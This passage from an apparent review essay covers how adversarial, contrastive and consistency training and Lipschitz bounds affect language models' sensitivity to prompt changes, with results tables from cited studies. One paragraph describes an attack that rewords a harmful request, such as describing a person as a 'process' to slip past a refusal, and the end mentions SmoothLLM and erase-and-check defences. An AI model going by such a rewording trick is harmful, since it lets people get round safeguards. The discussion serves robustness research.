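Here x is the sentence's embeddings, x̃ is a perturbed version of them, and ℓ is the difference between the model's two predictions. FreeLB trains the model to give the correct label under perturbation, while this penalty only trains it to make similar predictions for x and x̃. SMART also penalizes updates that change the model's predictions too much from one training step to the next.

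Jiang and colleagues trained BERT with a smoothness penalty and a penalty on updates, and its scores rose on all eight GLUE tasks they reported. The largest gain was on RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has only 2,500 training examples, and accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. It was 70.8% without the smoothness penalty and 71.2% without the penalty on updates, so either penalty alone produced nearly the whole gain. Both probably helped by preventing the model from overfitting a small training set. On MNLI, which has 393,000 examples, removing the smoothness penalty reduced the gain from 1.1 percentage points to 0.3.

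### NEFTune and longer answers

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to chatbots' token embeddings during instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns from examples of instructions and answers. Each noise value is a random number between −1 and 1 multiplied by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens, d is the number of values in each embedding, and α sets the strength. The overall size of the noise (its Euclidean norm) is therefore about α/√3 regardless of text length.

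They tested the models on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Llama 2 7B won 29.8% of the comparisons when trained on the Alpaca dataset without noise and 64.7% when trained on it with noise. On three other datasets, noise raised the win rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Results on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

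Noise also made the Alpaca-trained model's answers almost three times as long, averaging 1,062 characters instead of 375, and GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues examined the effect of length with the older Llama 1, whose win rate rose from 32.4% to 62.0% with noise. Asking the model trained without noise for long and comprehensive answers raised its win rate to 48.0%, about half the gain, although these answers averaged only 621 characters. Preventing the model from stopping early produced answers of 1,111 characters but a win rate of only 38.6%. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but neither control produced natural answers of the same length as NEFTune's.

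The researchers also compared 140 pairs of answers themselves, in random order. They preferred the noise-trained model's answer in 88 cases and the other model's in 30, and called 22 draws. The noise-trained model's win rate was 75% excluding draws, compared with 93% when GPT-4 judged the two models. A bias toward long answers could explain part of the difference.

Later tests showed smaller effects. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained models on 1,000 Alpaca examples with long answers, which they had rewritten to improve quality. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version that compares models with GPT-4 Turbo, NEFTune raised the win rate of Llama 2 7B from 6.0% to 7.9% while lengthening its answers by only 4%. The gains for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B were 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, two of the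 three models improved slightly and the third got slightly worse.

In the *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024), human judges preferred the version of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with NEFTune in 55% of comparisons. When its developers trained on their full 4 million examples, the figure fell to 48%. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), which added noise inside selected layers, also reports improvements in only some settings.

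AlpacaEval now offers a score that estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. But *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that this estimate can be wrong when one model's answers are consistently longer than the other's, so the score might not resolve the question for the original Alpaca result.

Jain and colleagues say NEFTune helps because noise keeps the model from copying the wording, format and length of its training answers. Alpaca's answers are short, and the model trained with noise reproduced them less closely. The explanation fits the later results, in which the benefit shrank when the training answers were longer or there were many more examples. None of these tests measured whether NEFTune makes a chatbot less sensitive to its prompt, or less likely to respond to a one-word change in an instruction.

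### Perturbations smaller than a word

The perturbations in these experiments were very small. When Jain and colleagues added noise to 5,200 Alpaca examples at the strengths they used for training, every noisy embedding was still closest to its original token. A model can ignore such noise without confusing "now" with "not", for the same reason that Yang and colleagues' classifier can ignore changes smaller than r. But training on this noise doesn't teach the model to ignore changes that a user could type.

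Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared this kind of training with methods that change the text itself. They trained BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using two datasets, IMDB and MR, then attacked it with four programs that replace words. The table gives accuracy on unaltered reviews and the average success rate of the attacks, both in percent.

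| Training method | IMDB accuracy | IMDB attack success | MR accuracy | MR attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 63.8 | 85.3 | 62.0 |
| Adversarial, on embeddings | 93.8 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 60.5 |
| Smoothness penalty, on embeddings | 93.2 | 71.4 | 86.5 | 61.5 |
| Adversarial word replacement (A2T) | 92.6 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 56.1 |
| Back-translation | 93.4 | 41.6 | 85.0 | 56.5 |

Adversarial training on embeddings improved accuracy on both datasets, but it gave little protection against word replacement on MR and made the model more vulnerable on IMDB. The smoothness penalty had mixed effects on accuracy. When Altinisik and colleagues tested the MR models on Yelp reviews, the model trained with the penalty was 81.8% accurate, compared with 87.1% after ordinary training. These results weaken the empirical argument, because the training that most consistently improved accuracy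 did not make the model reliably insensitive to changes in wording.

A2T made the model more resistant to word replacement but lowered its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on IMDB and 1.7 on MR. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that replacing single words sometimes changes a review's meaning while the training label stays the same.

The best evidence that insensitivity does little harm comes from back-translation, which rewords training reviews by translating them into another language and back. It reduced the success rate of attacks on IMDB by 22 percentage points and barely changed accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues attribute this to the translation system using the whole text, which makes it less likely to change the meaning. But accuracy doesn't always reveal obstinate errors, and it didn't when Chen and colleagues trained BERT with SAFER. None of the four attacks tested whether the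 model still responded to an antonym or an added "not".

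## The case that the cost depends on which differences training marks as irrelevant

On the third view, what a model learns to ignore depends on the pairs of prompts it is trained on. A developer who wants stable answers usually collects pairs that should get the same response, such as an instruction and its rewording, and trains the model to treat them alike. If the data has no pairs that should get different responses, a model that ignores every small change, including an added "not", fits the data as well as one that ignores only harmless changes.

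### Pairs that should match

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, introduced a loss for training a network f on pairs of images. If D = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ is the distance between the network's outputs for two inputs, the loss for a pair marked "same" is

½ · D²

A network that gives every input the same output has D = 0 for every pair, so its loss is zero. Hadsell and colleagues warn that training only on similar pairs usually leads to this collapse.

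A model can also reach zero loss while remaining useful. Write a prompt as (q, a), where q is a question and a is text added to it, and suppose each training pair consists of a question with and without an addition. Any function of the form

f(q, a) = g(q)

has zero loss, whatever g is. Such a model could answer every bare question correctly and be completely blind to added text. If the additions in training were all remarks like "I think it's A", it would be right to ignore them, but it would also ignore "Answer in French". A model that ignored the remarks and followed the request for French would have zero loss too, so the loss doesn't favour either model.

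Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B, a Google model that reads medical images, to give matching answers to reworded yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they used only a loss that penalized mismatched answers, the model learned to say "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy became no better than guessing. Adding a loss that penalized wrong answers prevented this. The share of questions on which a rewording changed the answer then fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance in a test of 158 questions.

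The correct answers helped because half of them were "no", so the model had to tell some questions apart. That doesn't guarantee it can separate nearly identical questions. "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out pneumothorax?" need opposite answers. On one X-ray, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature inside the model that was active for questions of the first kind and inactive for those of the second. In another case, the same feature changed between two harmless rewordings. Training that weakened this feature would make answers more stable, but it might also make the model worse at distinguishing questions about whether a condition is present from questions about whether it is absent. The accuracy figures don't settle whether that happened.

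Training can avoid collapse even when it doesn't use correct answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for giving similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. The training prevents collapse with a KL penalty, which in this kind of training usually keeps a model close to its starting point. Accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 42.0% to 51.5%. The paper attributes this to correct answers recurring across rewordings more often than invented ones.

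### Pairs that should differ

Hadsell and colleagues avoided collapse by adding pairs marked "different", each with the loss

½ · max(0, m − D)²

This loss is zero once the two outputs are at least m apart, where m is a margin chosen in advance. A blind function, which gives both inputs the same output, now has a loss of ½m² on every such pair.

Suppose the hospital clerk writes, "Include the names of patients who waited over 2 hours." The table shows how far each of four possible models places three variants from this original, and each model's total loss for m = 1.

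| | Untrained | Blind | Ignores numbers | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewording: "Name the patients who waited more than 2 hours" | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negation: "Don't include the names of patients who waited over 2 hours" | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Changed number: "Include the names of patients who waited over 4 hours" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss with only the rewording, marked "same" | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
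| Loss after adding the negation, marked "different" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss after also adding the changed number, marked "different" | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

With only the "same" pair, the last three models have equal loss. Adding the negation gives the blind model a higher loss than the untrained one, but the model that ignores numbers still has zero loss until the data include a changed number. Chen and colleagues used a similar margin between synonyms and antonyms in Balanced Adversarial Training to reduce both fickle and obstinate errors.

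A model that puts the input with the changed number far from the original can't have a small Lipschitz constant, and the limit on certified radii still applies to it. This is acceptable on the third view, because the goal is for the model to ignore chosen changes, however sharply it reacts to others.

Hadsell and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten 4s and 9s, including copies shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels. When they marked only the images with the most similar pixels as "same", the network sorted the digits into five clusters, one for each position. When they also marked shifted copies of a digit as "same", the network ignored position and grouped the digits by shape. Both cases used the same images and type of network, so the choice of pairs determined what the network ignored.

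### Stable answers across rewordings

In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer consistently without giving them any correct answers. The model answers each question under 4 to 15 templates that word the same request differently. If more than half of its answers agree, the majority answer becomes the training label for every template. With seven votes for "yes" and three for "no", for example, the model learns to answer "yes" to all ten versions. The method skips questions without a majority. A second loss pulls the model's output on dissenting and less confident versions toward its average output on the versions where it gave the majority answer most confidently.

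They tested the method on 11 datasets using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Agreement, the chance that two random templates produce the same answer, rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points. The mean F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 8.9 points. The majority labels alone produced nearly all of these gains, raising agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. The full method brought similar gains for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

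More agreement didn't always mean better answers. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Qwen's agreement rose from 85% to 87% while its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. The majority labels were least reliable on this dataset, so the training reinforced many wrong answers.

Hejabi and colleagues also checked for collapse by measuring distances between the model's internal representations. On RTE, the sentence-pair task, examples with the same correct label moved closer together and the average representations of the two labels moved slightly apart, so the model still distinguished the labels. But each average covers many unrelated sentences, so we can't tell from it whether the model separates two prompts that differ by one word. All the templates for a question had the same meaning, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test stronger edits to characters,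 words or sentences.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, used both kinds of pair. Their method adds the following term to the usual loss for producing the right answer:

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of an example and of the same example with a reworded instruction. Each s⁻ is the original example's similarity to a "hard negative", an example that should be treated differently. τ, set to 0.05, controls how much small gaps between these similarities affect the loss. If the rewording and a single negative both have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.69. If the negative's similarity drops to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.13.

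The researchers started from Alpaca, an early chatbot built on Llama, and tested it on ten language-understanding datasets with instructions it hadn't seen in training. Accuracy averaged about 2.5 percentage points higher than after ordinary tuning on the same data. The largest gain was 4.4 points, on instructions in which a program had replaced words with similar ones.

The training pairs contained only paraphrases, yet the model also handled typos and random strings at the end of an instruction better. Its insensitivity had spread beyond paraphrases. This was useful here, but a similar spread seems to have made Chen and colleagues' models more likely to ignore antonyms.

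The negatives don't protect against this, because they keep the instruction and change the input and the answer. For instance, the model might be asked whether a sentence is grammatical, once with a correct sentence and once with a faulty one. It has to tell the sentences apart, but no pair trains it to tell an instruction from its negation. The test had the same gap, since all its edits were meant to preserve meaning. Neither study tested small changes to an instruction that should change the response.

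Suitable pairs can be made. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses a similar loss to train text embeddings, with negatives that share most of their words with the original but contradict it. Adding such pairs to instruction tuning would directly test the third view.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, retested contrastive instruction tuning and a form of consistency training on four newer Llama and Qwen models. Both improved overall performance but did not reliably make answers to individual questions more stable, and their gains did not carry over from the training tasks to new ones. This may be partly because the contrastive method compares the model's representations after the last word of the answer. Sadrieh concludes that it aligns representations of the answers instead of the prompts.

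### Changes that an average hides

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, as it did in Ackerman and colleagues' tests. Suppose a model gets one question right every time and another half the time. If added text reverses those rates, the average stays at 75%, although each rate has moved by 50 points. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured such changes by putting about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions. For question i, let Δᵢ be the change in the model's chance of answering correctly. They compared three figures:

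- the average change, which is the mean of Δᵢ
- instability, which is the mean of |Δᵢ|
- worst-tail degradation, which is the average loss among the 10% of questions that suffered most

They asked each question 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without, then subtracted the instability and degradation expected from random variation alone. The table shows the results in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

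| Model and test | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MMLU-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

These models answered without extended reasoning. Even a low level of reasoning sharply reduced both problems for GPT-5.4, though its performance still dropped on some questions. The affected questions differed between models, and the average correlation between the models' changes on MMLU-Pro was zero, so a developer can't find one model's affected questions by testing another.

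Training after the initial stage sometimes made models less stable. On an older version of the test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 12B rose from 58.5% to 78.5% after instruction tuning and related training, but its worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

The made-up words should never change an answer, so the study measured fickle errors and not lost responsiveness. But an average can hide obstinate errors in the same way. If consistency training fixes ten fickle errors and causes ten obstinate ones, the average score on a test containing both kinds of question will stay the same. A better test would pair each prompt with one harmless variant and one variant that needs a different response, then count a success only when the model responds correctly to all three.

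### Deciding which differences matter

The third view depends on someone marking the pairs correctly, which is hard even with carefully prepared data. Sadrieh used a public collection of human-written templates that were supposed to be alternative prompts for the same examples. Some of the templates turned a sentence-completion question into a topic-classification question, so he had to filter the collection by hand. Whoever marks the pairs must also know the task, since "over 2 hours" and "at least 2 hours" are interchangeable in a casual summary but not in a legal deadline.

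The most informative "different" pairs are often the hardest to mark. *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (2026) trains models to check whether a document supports a claim. It warns that the most similar pairs with opposite labels may be ambiguous or mislabelled, so it filters out risky ones. Filtering reduces mistakes in training, but it may also remove the near-identical prompts that a model most needs to practise on.

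No list of differences can be complete either. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose a partial solution for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They argue that irrelevant features, such as length and formatting, are too numerous to list, while the qualities that make an answer good are fewer. They use a language model to name those qualities, then create pairs of answers that differ in one of them. To teach the reward model what to ignore, they attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and mark them as tied. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%.

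Listing what matters is probably harder for instructions. Accuracy and relevance matter for most answers, but a user can make almost anything matter, including capital letters, the order of a list or the number of spaces in a line of code. General training in following instructions covers far more of these cases than a hand-made list. On the third view, training on "same" pairs should do less harm when developers keep that general training alongside it.

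An attacker can look for input changes that still affect the model's answers after training. Sadrieh found that consistency training worked only on prompts like those in its training data, which suggests that unfamiliar rewordings could still change a model's answers. Training pairs labeled "different" can create openings too. If a model learns that "kill a Python process" is harmless and "kill a person" is not, an attacker can describe the person as a process. Developers can search for such attacks and add them to the training data, but for each one they must decide which honest requests look similar and should still get an answer.

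## Transformers with bounded sensitivity and learning from the prompt

A model trained on pairs of prompts can still react sharply to differences that matter, whereas a strict bound on the Lipschitz constant limits its reaction to every change, including those that matter. Whether a language model can work under such a bound depends largely on attention, the operation that lets a transformer use one part of a prompt while processing another.

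### Why ordinary attention has no bound

From each token's vector, attention computes a query q, a key k and a value v by multiplying the vector by three learned matrices. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in a query, and the products qᵢ·kⱼ/√d are called scores. The softmax turns scores into weights.

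Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant. In the simplest case, each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. If token i is 0, all its scores are 0 and its output is the plain average of the n tokens. The rate at which that output changes with token i is then

1/n + the variance of the tokens

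For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the rate is about 67, so moving the first token by 0.001 moves its output by 0.067. For 0, 100 and −100, it is about 6,667. Spreading the tokens further apart raises the rate without limit, so no single K covers every input.

The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) traces attention's unbounded sensitivity to multiplying one token by another to get a score. The softmax isn't the cause, since Nair (2026) proved in *SoftMax Is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the attention weights never change by more than half as much as the scores.

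In a working transformer, normalization layers keep the token vectors from growing without limit. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if no token vector is longer than R, the Lipschitz constant of attention over n tokens is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

where V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and the bars give the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For long prompts, this grows like √n, so a prompt four times as long has twice the bound. The worst case arises when every token attends to the same one. Moving that token moves all n outputs by the same amount, and the Euclidean length of the combined change is √n times as large.

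Sensitivity usually grew more slowly on real text. Castin and colleagues measured single attention layers on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news stories. In BERT and an untrained GPT-2, sensitivity grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so a passage 16 times as long had about twice the sensitivity. In the trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had larger token vectors.

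These figures add up the changes at all positions, so they don't imply that a chatbot reacts more strongly to each word of a long prompt, and there is some evidence that it reacts less. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) examined the last layer of Qwen and Llama 3 models on prompts of 16 to 512 tokens. It estimated the co-Lipschitz constant, a lower limit on how far apart two outputs are relative to their inputs. For the pairs of prompts that were hardest to separate, this constant tended to fall as prompts got longer, especially in the larger models, although no two sampled prompts had identical representations. A one-word edit may therefore change the representation less in a long prompt, which would make obstinate errors more likely.

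### Building the limit into attention

Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention with bounded sensitivity. Its scores are based on the squared distance between a query and a key instead of their product, and the same matrix produces both the query and the key. If a change to the input or output is measured by the largest change in any single number, the bound grows only with the logarithm of prompt length.

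They tested it by predicting the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The table shows the test loss at three depths and the best loss at any depth, where lower is better.

| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.061 | 1.017 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
| Distance-based | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| Distance-based, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

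Dividing each attention layer by its bound made the model clearly worse at a given depth, but adding layers made up most of the difference. Models with ordinary attention failed to train beyond 10 layers at the fixed learning rate used in the experiment, while both bounded versions trained with 18. These results are encouraging, but Kim and colleagues bounded only the attention, so the rest of the network could still amplify small input changes.

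*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) gives a sensitivity bound for Sinkhorn attention that does not depend on prompt length. Sinkhorn attention normalizes the attention each token receives as well as the attention it gives to others, which prevents the worst case, where every token attends to the same one. It might also make instructions harder to follow, because obeying "Answer in French" at the start of a prompt can depend on many later tokens attending to those few words.

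### Capping every matrix during training

Bounding a whole transformer's sensitivity requires a limit on every layer. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues did this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) by capping the singular values of the weight matrices. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and the largest is its Lipschitz constant.

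Each training step changes the weights and can push a singular value above the cap. With AdamW, a common algorithm for updating the weights, the size of this increase is hard to predict. Newhouse and colleagues mainly used another algorithm, Muon, whose updates can raise a singular value by no more than the learning rate. They could therefore calculate a correction just strong enough to enforce the cap after each step.

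One such correction, the spectral soft cap, replaces every singular value x with p₂(p₁(x)), where

p₁(x) = x − αx³ and p₂(x) = x + αx³

The method trims large singular values and leaves small ones almost unchanged. With α = 0.2, a singular value of 1.1 falls to 0.95, while one of 0.2 falls only to 0.19996. Spectral normalization, an older method, divides the whole matrix by a single number, which shrinks all its singular values. In tests on 800 small transformers, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW for a given Lipschitz bound when both used the same standard methods.

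The researchers also removed the normalization layers and divided the attention scores by d instead of √d. Finally, they changed how each block of layers adds its output to the running representation x:

new x = (1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

where N is the number of blocks. If the network has a bound of L before a block, and the block has a bound of B, the new bound is

L · (1 − 1/N + B/N)

The larger model had 24 blocks. If B = 1 for every block, each block's factor is 1, so depth does not increase the bound. If B = 100, each factor is about 5.1, and the product of all 24 is about 10¹⁷.

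Strict bounds worked well at small scale. A 2-million-parameter transformer with a sensitivity bound below 2 correctly predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works 60% of the time. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

The results were much worse for a 145-million-parameter model trained on web text. The baseline here was a highly tuned version of GPT-2.

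| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Cap of 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Cap of 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Cap of 8, spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Cap of 16, spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

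The model with a bound of 10 gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 0.6%, compared with 3.8% for the baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. Image models have been scaled further under strict bounds, and *LipNeXt* (Hu et al., 2026) extended Lipschitz-based certification to networks with billions of parameters.

### What the bounds leave open

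The 10²⁶⁴ figure is an upper limit on sensitivity, and the real value could be far lower. Multiplying the layers' bounds assumes that a change reaches every layer in the direction that layer is most sensitive to. The attention bound is also pessimistic because it increases with the size of the queries, keys and values, and Newhouse and colleagues use the largest sizes the weights could produce. These sizes grow from layer to layer.

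In practice, the largest activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's maximum. The model was therefore operating far from the worst case, and its enormous bound isn't evidence that it was highly sensitive. Small activations don't prove that it was insensitive either, since they can still change quickly when the input changes. Measuring the Jacobian on real prompts, as Castin and colleagues did for single layers, could show how sensitive the model was.

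The bound of 10 is also looser than it sounds. Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two prompts as the root mean square difference between their embeddings at the token position where they differ most. Since they keep each embedding's root mean square at 1, any two prompts of the same length are at most 2 apart. The scores for the next token can then differ by at most 20, again as a root mean square. Because this averages over the whole vocabulary, the scores of a few tokens could change much more. The overall bound therefore allows a strong reaction when "now" becomes "not".

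The cap of 1 on every matrix probably explains most of the lost accuracy, because it restricts what each layer can do, including how narrowly attention can focus. Rescaling the finished model's scores wouldn't recover that accuracy.

### Looking up one item among many

Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 customers with their phone numbers, and the user asks for one of the numbers. To copy it, an attention head should put nearly all its weight on that customer. If the right item's score is s higher than each of the other 999, its weight is

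eˢ / (eˢ + 999)

For a weight of 99%, eˢ must be 999 × 99, so s = ln(98,901), or about 11.5. If the user asks for a different customer, the difference between the two customers' scores must change from +11.5 to −11.5, a swing of 23. If the two queries are 1 apart, the Lipschitz constant of this difference must be at least 23. If the names are similar and their queries are only 0.1 apart, it must be at least 230. Retrieval by attention therefore requires a sharp function, especially for items that are easy to confuse.

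Dividing the scores by d makes this much harder. For queries and keys with 128 entries and a root mean square of 1, the usual division by √d allows scores from −11.3 to 11.3, so a lead of 11.5 is possible. Dividing by d limits scores to between −1 and 1, so the largest possible lead is 2. That puts only 0.7% of the weight on the right customer, compared with 0.1% if the weight were spread evenly. Later layers could amplify this preference, but that would also require sensitivity. Newhouse and colleagues tuned an extra multiplier on the scores, so the exact limit in their model may have differed.

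Still, a lookup needs far less sensitivity than 10²⁶⁴. Their attention bound implies that a layer can produce a lead of s with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + 2s. This assumes that the layer's inputs have a root mean square of 1, the irrelevant keys are perpendicular to the query, and the value matrix doesn't stretch its inputs. The limit is then 24 for 1,000 items and only 38 for a million. In a network with 24 weighted blocks, one block with a constant of 24 would roughly double the overall bound. A developer might therefore preserve retrieval under a fairly strict bound by allowing a few attention layers to be more sensitive, instead of applying the same cap to every layer.

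### What a bounded transformer can represent

A theorem supports the idea that a bounded transformer can still be flexible. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, split the input into a query x and a context made up of token vectors y₁, y₂ and so on. Their attention layer computes

x − η · Σⱼ pⱼ A yⱼ

where the weights pⱼ are a softmax of the scores x·Ayⱼ. Because the same matrix A produces the scores and the values, the layer is a gradient-descent step on a convex function. If the step size η is small enough, the layer never moves two queries further apart, so it is 1-Lipschitz in the query.

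The theorem shows that transformers built from these layers can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context, for any chosen C. The approximation can be as close as desired, and the transformers that achieve it obey the same two limits. The architecture therefore adds no restriction beyond the limits themselves.

Those limits can still be severe. Furuya and colleagues measure the distance between two contexts by how far their tokens have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. Replacing one word in a 1,000-token prompt with another word a distance of 1 away counts as a change of 0.001. For that word to move the output by 5, C must be at least 5,000. With a small C, a single "not" in a long prompt could barely change the model's output, however well the model approximated the functions it was allowed to learn.

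The theorem also assumes that the token vectors lie in a bounded region and that the output is a single number, whereas a chatbot scores tens of thousands of possible tokens. Furuya and colleagues expect that extending it to outputs with many numbers would require new methods. The theorem doesn't establish how large the network must be or whether training would find the right weights. The permitted step size depends on the range of inputs that reach each layer, which is hard to estimate in practice.

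According to Furuya and colleagues, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence* (2026) constructs a 1-Lipschitz attention layer from similar gradient flows but uses proximal maps, which solve a small minimization problem at each step. The 1-Lipschitz guarantee limits how much the layer's output can change when its input changes. Furuya and colleagues' theorem concerns what a network of such layers can compute.

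### Steep tasks and sharp models

In-context learning involves two Lipschitz constants, the model's own and that of the task being learned. If a prompt contains examples of inputs and answers, the task is the function f that connects them, and its constant L measures how quickly the right answer can change with the input. Either constant can be large while the other is small.

*Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Li, Duan and Liang, 2025) studied how L affects training. The model is a single attention layer that takes a prompt of many pairs of x and f(x), followed by a new x. It predicts f(x) for the new x by averaging the answers in the prompt, weighted by attention. The inputs come from a set of m vectors, each about Δ from the others, and every prompt uses a new function with the same L. To predict well, the model has to learn to attend to examples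 whose input matches the new one.

Up to a constant factor, they proved that the number of training steps needed is at most

m · log(m/ε) / (η δ² L² Δ²)

where ε is the target error, η is the learning rate and δ allows for some inputs appearing more often than others. Doubling L therefore cuts the limit on training time to a quarter. When f is steep, different inputs have clearly different answers, so attending to the wrong example causes a large error and a strong correction. Once L exceeds a threshold of about 1/(Δδ), the corrections become so large that training needs smaller steps, which adds a factor of 1/ε.

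They checked this by training a small one-block transformer on cosine functions with four possible inputs. The loss approached zero after about 250 passes through the training data for L = 0.1 and about 200 for L = 1.

In the theory, training ends with nearly all the attention on the matching examples, even when the task is smooth. A model can thus need sharp attention to learn a function that changes slowly. Li and colleagues put no limit on the model's own sensitivity, but their setup suggests what such a limit would do. If the matching examples could outscore the others by at most 2 points and the four inputs were equally common, the matching examples would receive at most 71% of the attention. The other 29% would pull the prediction towards the wrong answers, and the error would grow with L. Such a model would do worst on steep tasks, even though steeper tasks can speed up training for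 a model without the limit.

Transformers also have trouble learning another kind of sensitivity, where the output depends on many parts of the input at once. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any digit changes the answer. In *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that transformers computing such functions occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights, where a small change in the weights spoils the solution. Training therefore tends towards functions that depend on fewer parts of the input.

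This bias is a property of ordinary transformers and has little to do with a Lipschitz bound. It also needn't prevent a model from following a "not" or looking up a phone number. Changing the entry being looked up can change the answer completely, but changing any of the other 999 leaves it the same, so a lookup is not very sensitive by Hahn and Rofin's measure. Following a prompt with many interacting conditions, each of which can reverse the answer, is closer to computing parity and probably harder to learn.

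None of these studies tested whether a bounded transformer follows instructions or learns from examples in its prompt. Newhouse and colleagues measured only next-token loss and accuracy for their transformers, and Kim and colleagues tested character prediction. A model with 145 million parameters would follow instructions poorly even without a bound, but it could learn a simple lookup task. Researchers could train such models under different bounds, then vary the number of items and the similarity of their names to measure how much sensitivity lookup needs in practice.

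## Smoothing and certifying prompts

Developers can also make a model less sensitive to small input changes by running it on several altered copies of a prompt and combining the results. SmoothLLM changes random characters in each copy, and semantic smoothing rewords each copy. A related method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on shortened versions of the prompt. None of these methods changes the model's weights or bounds its layers, so testing a model with and without them isolates their effect.

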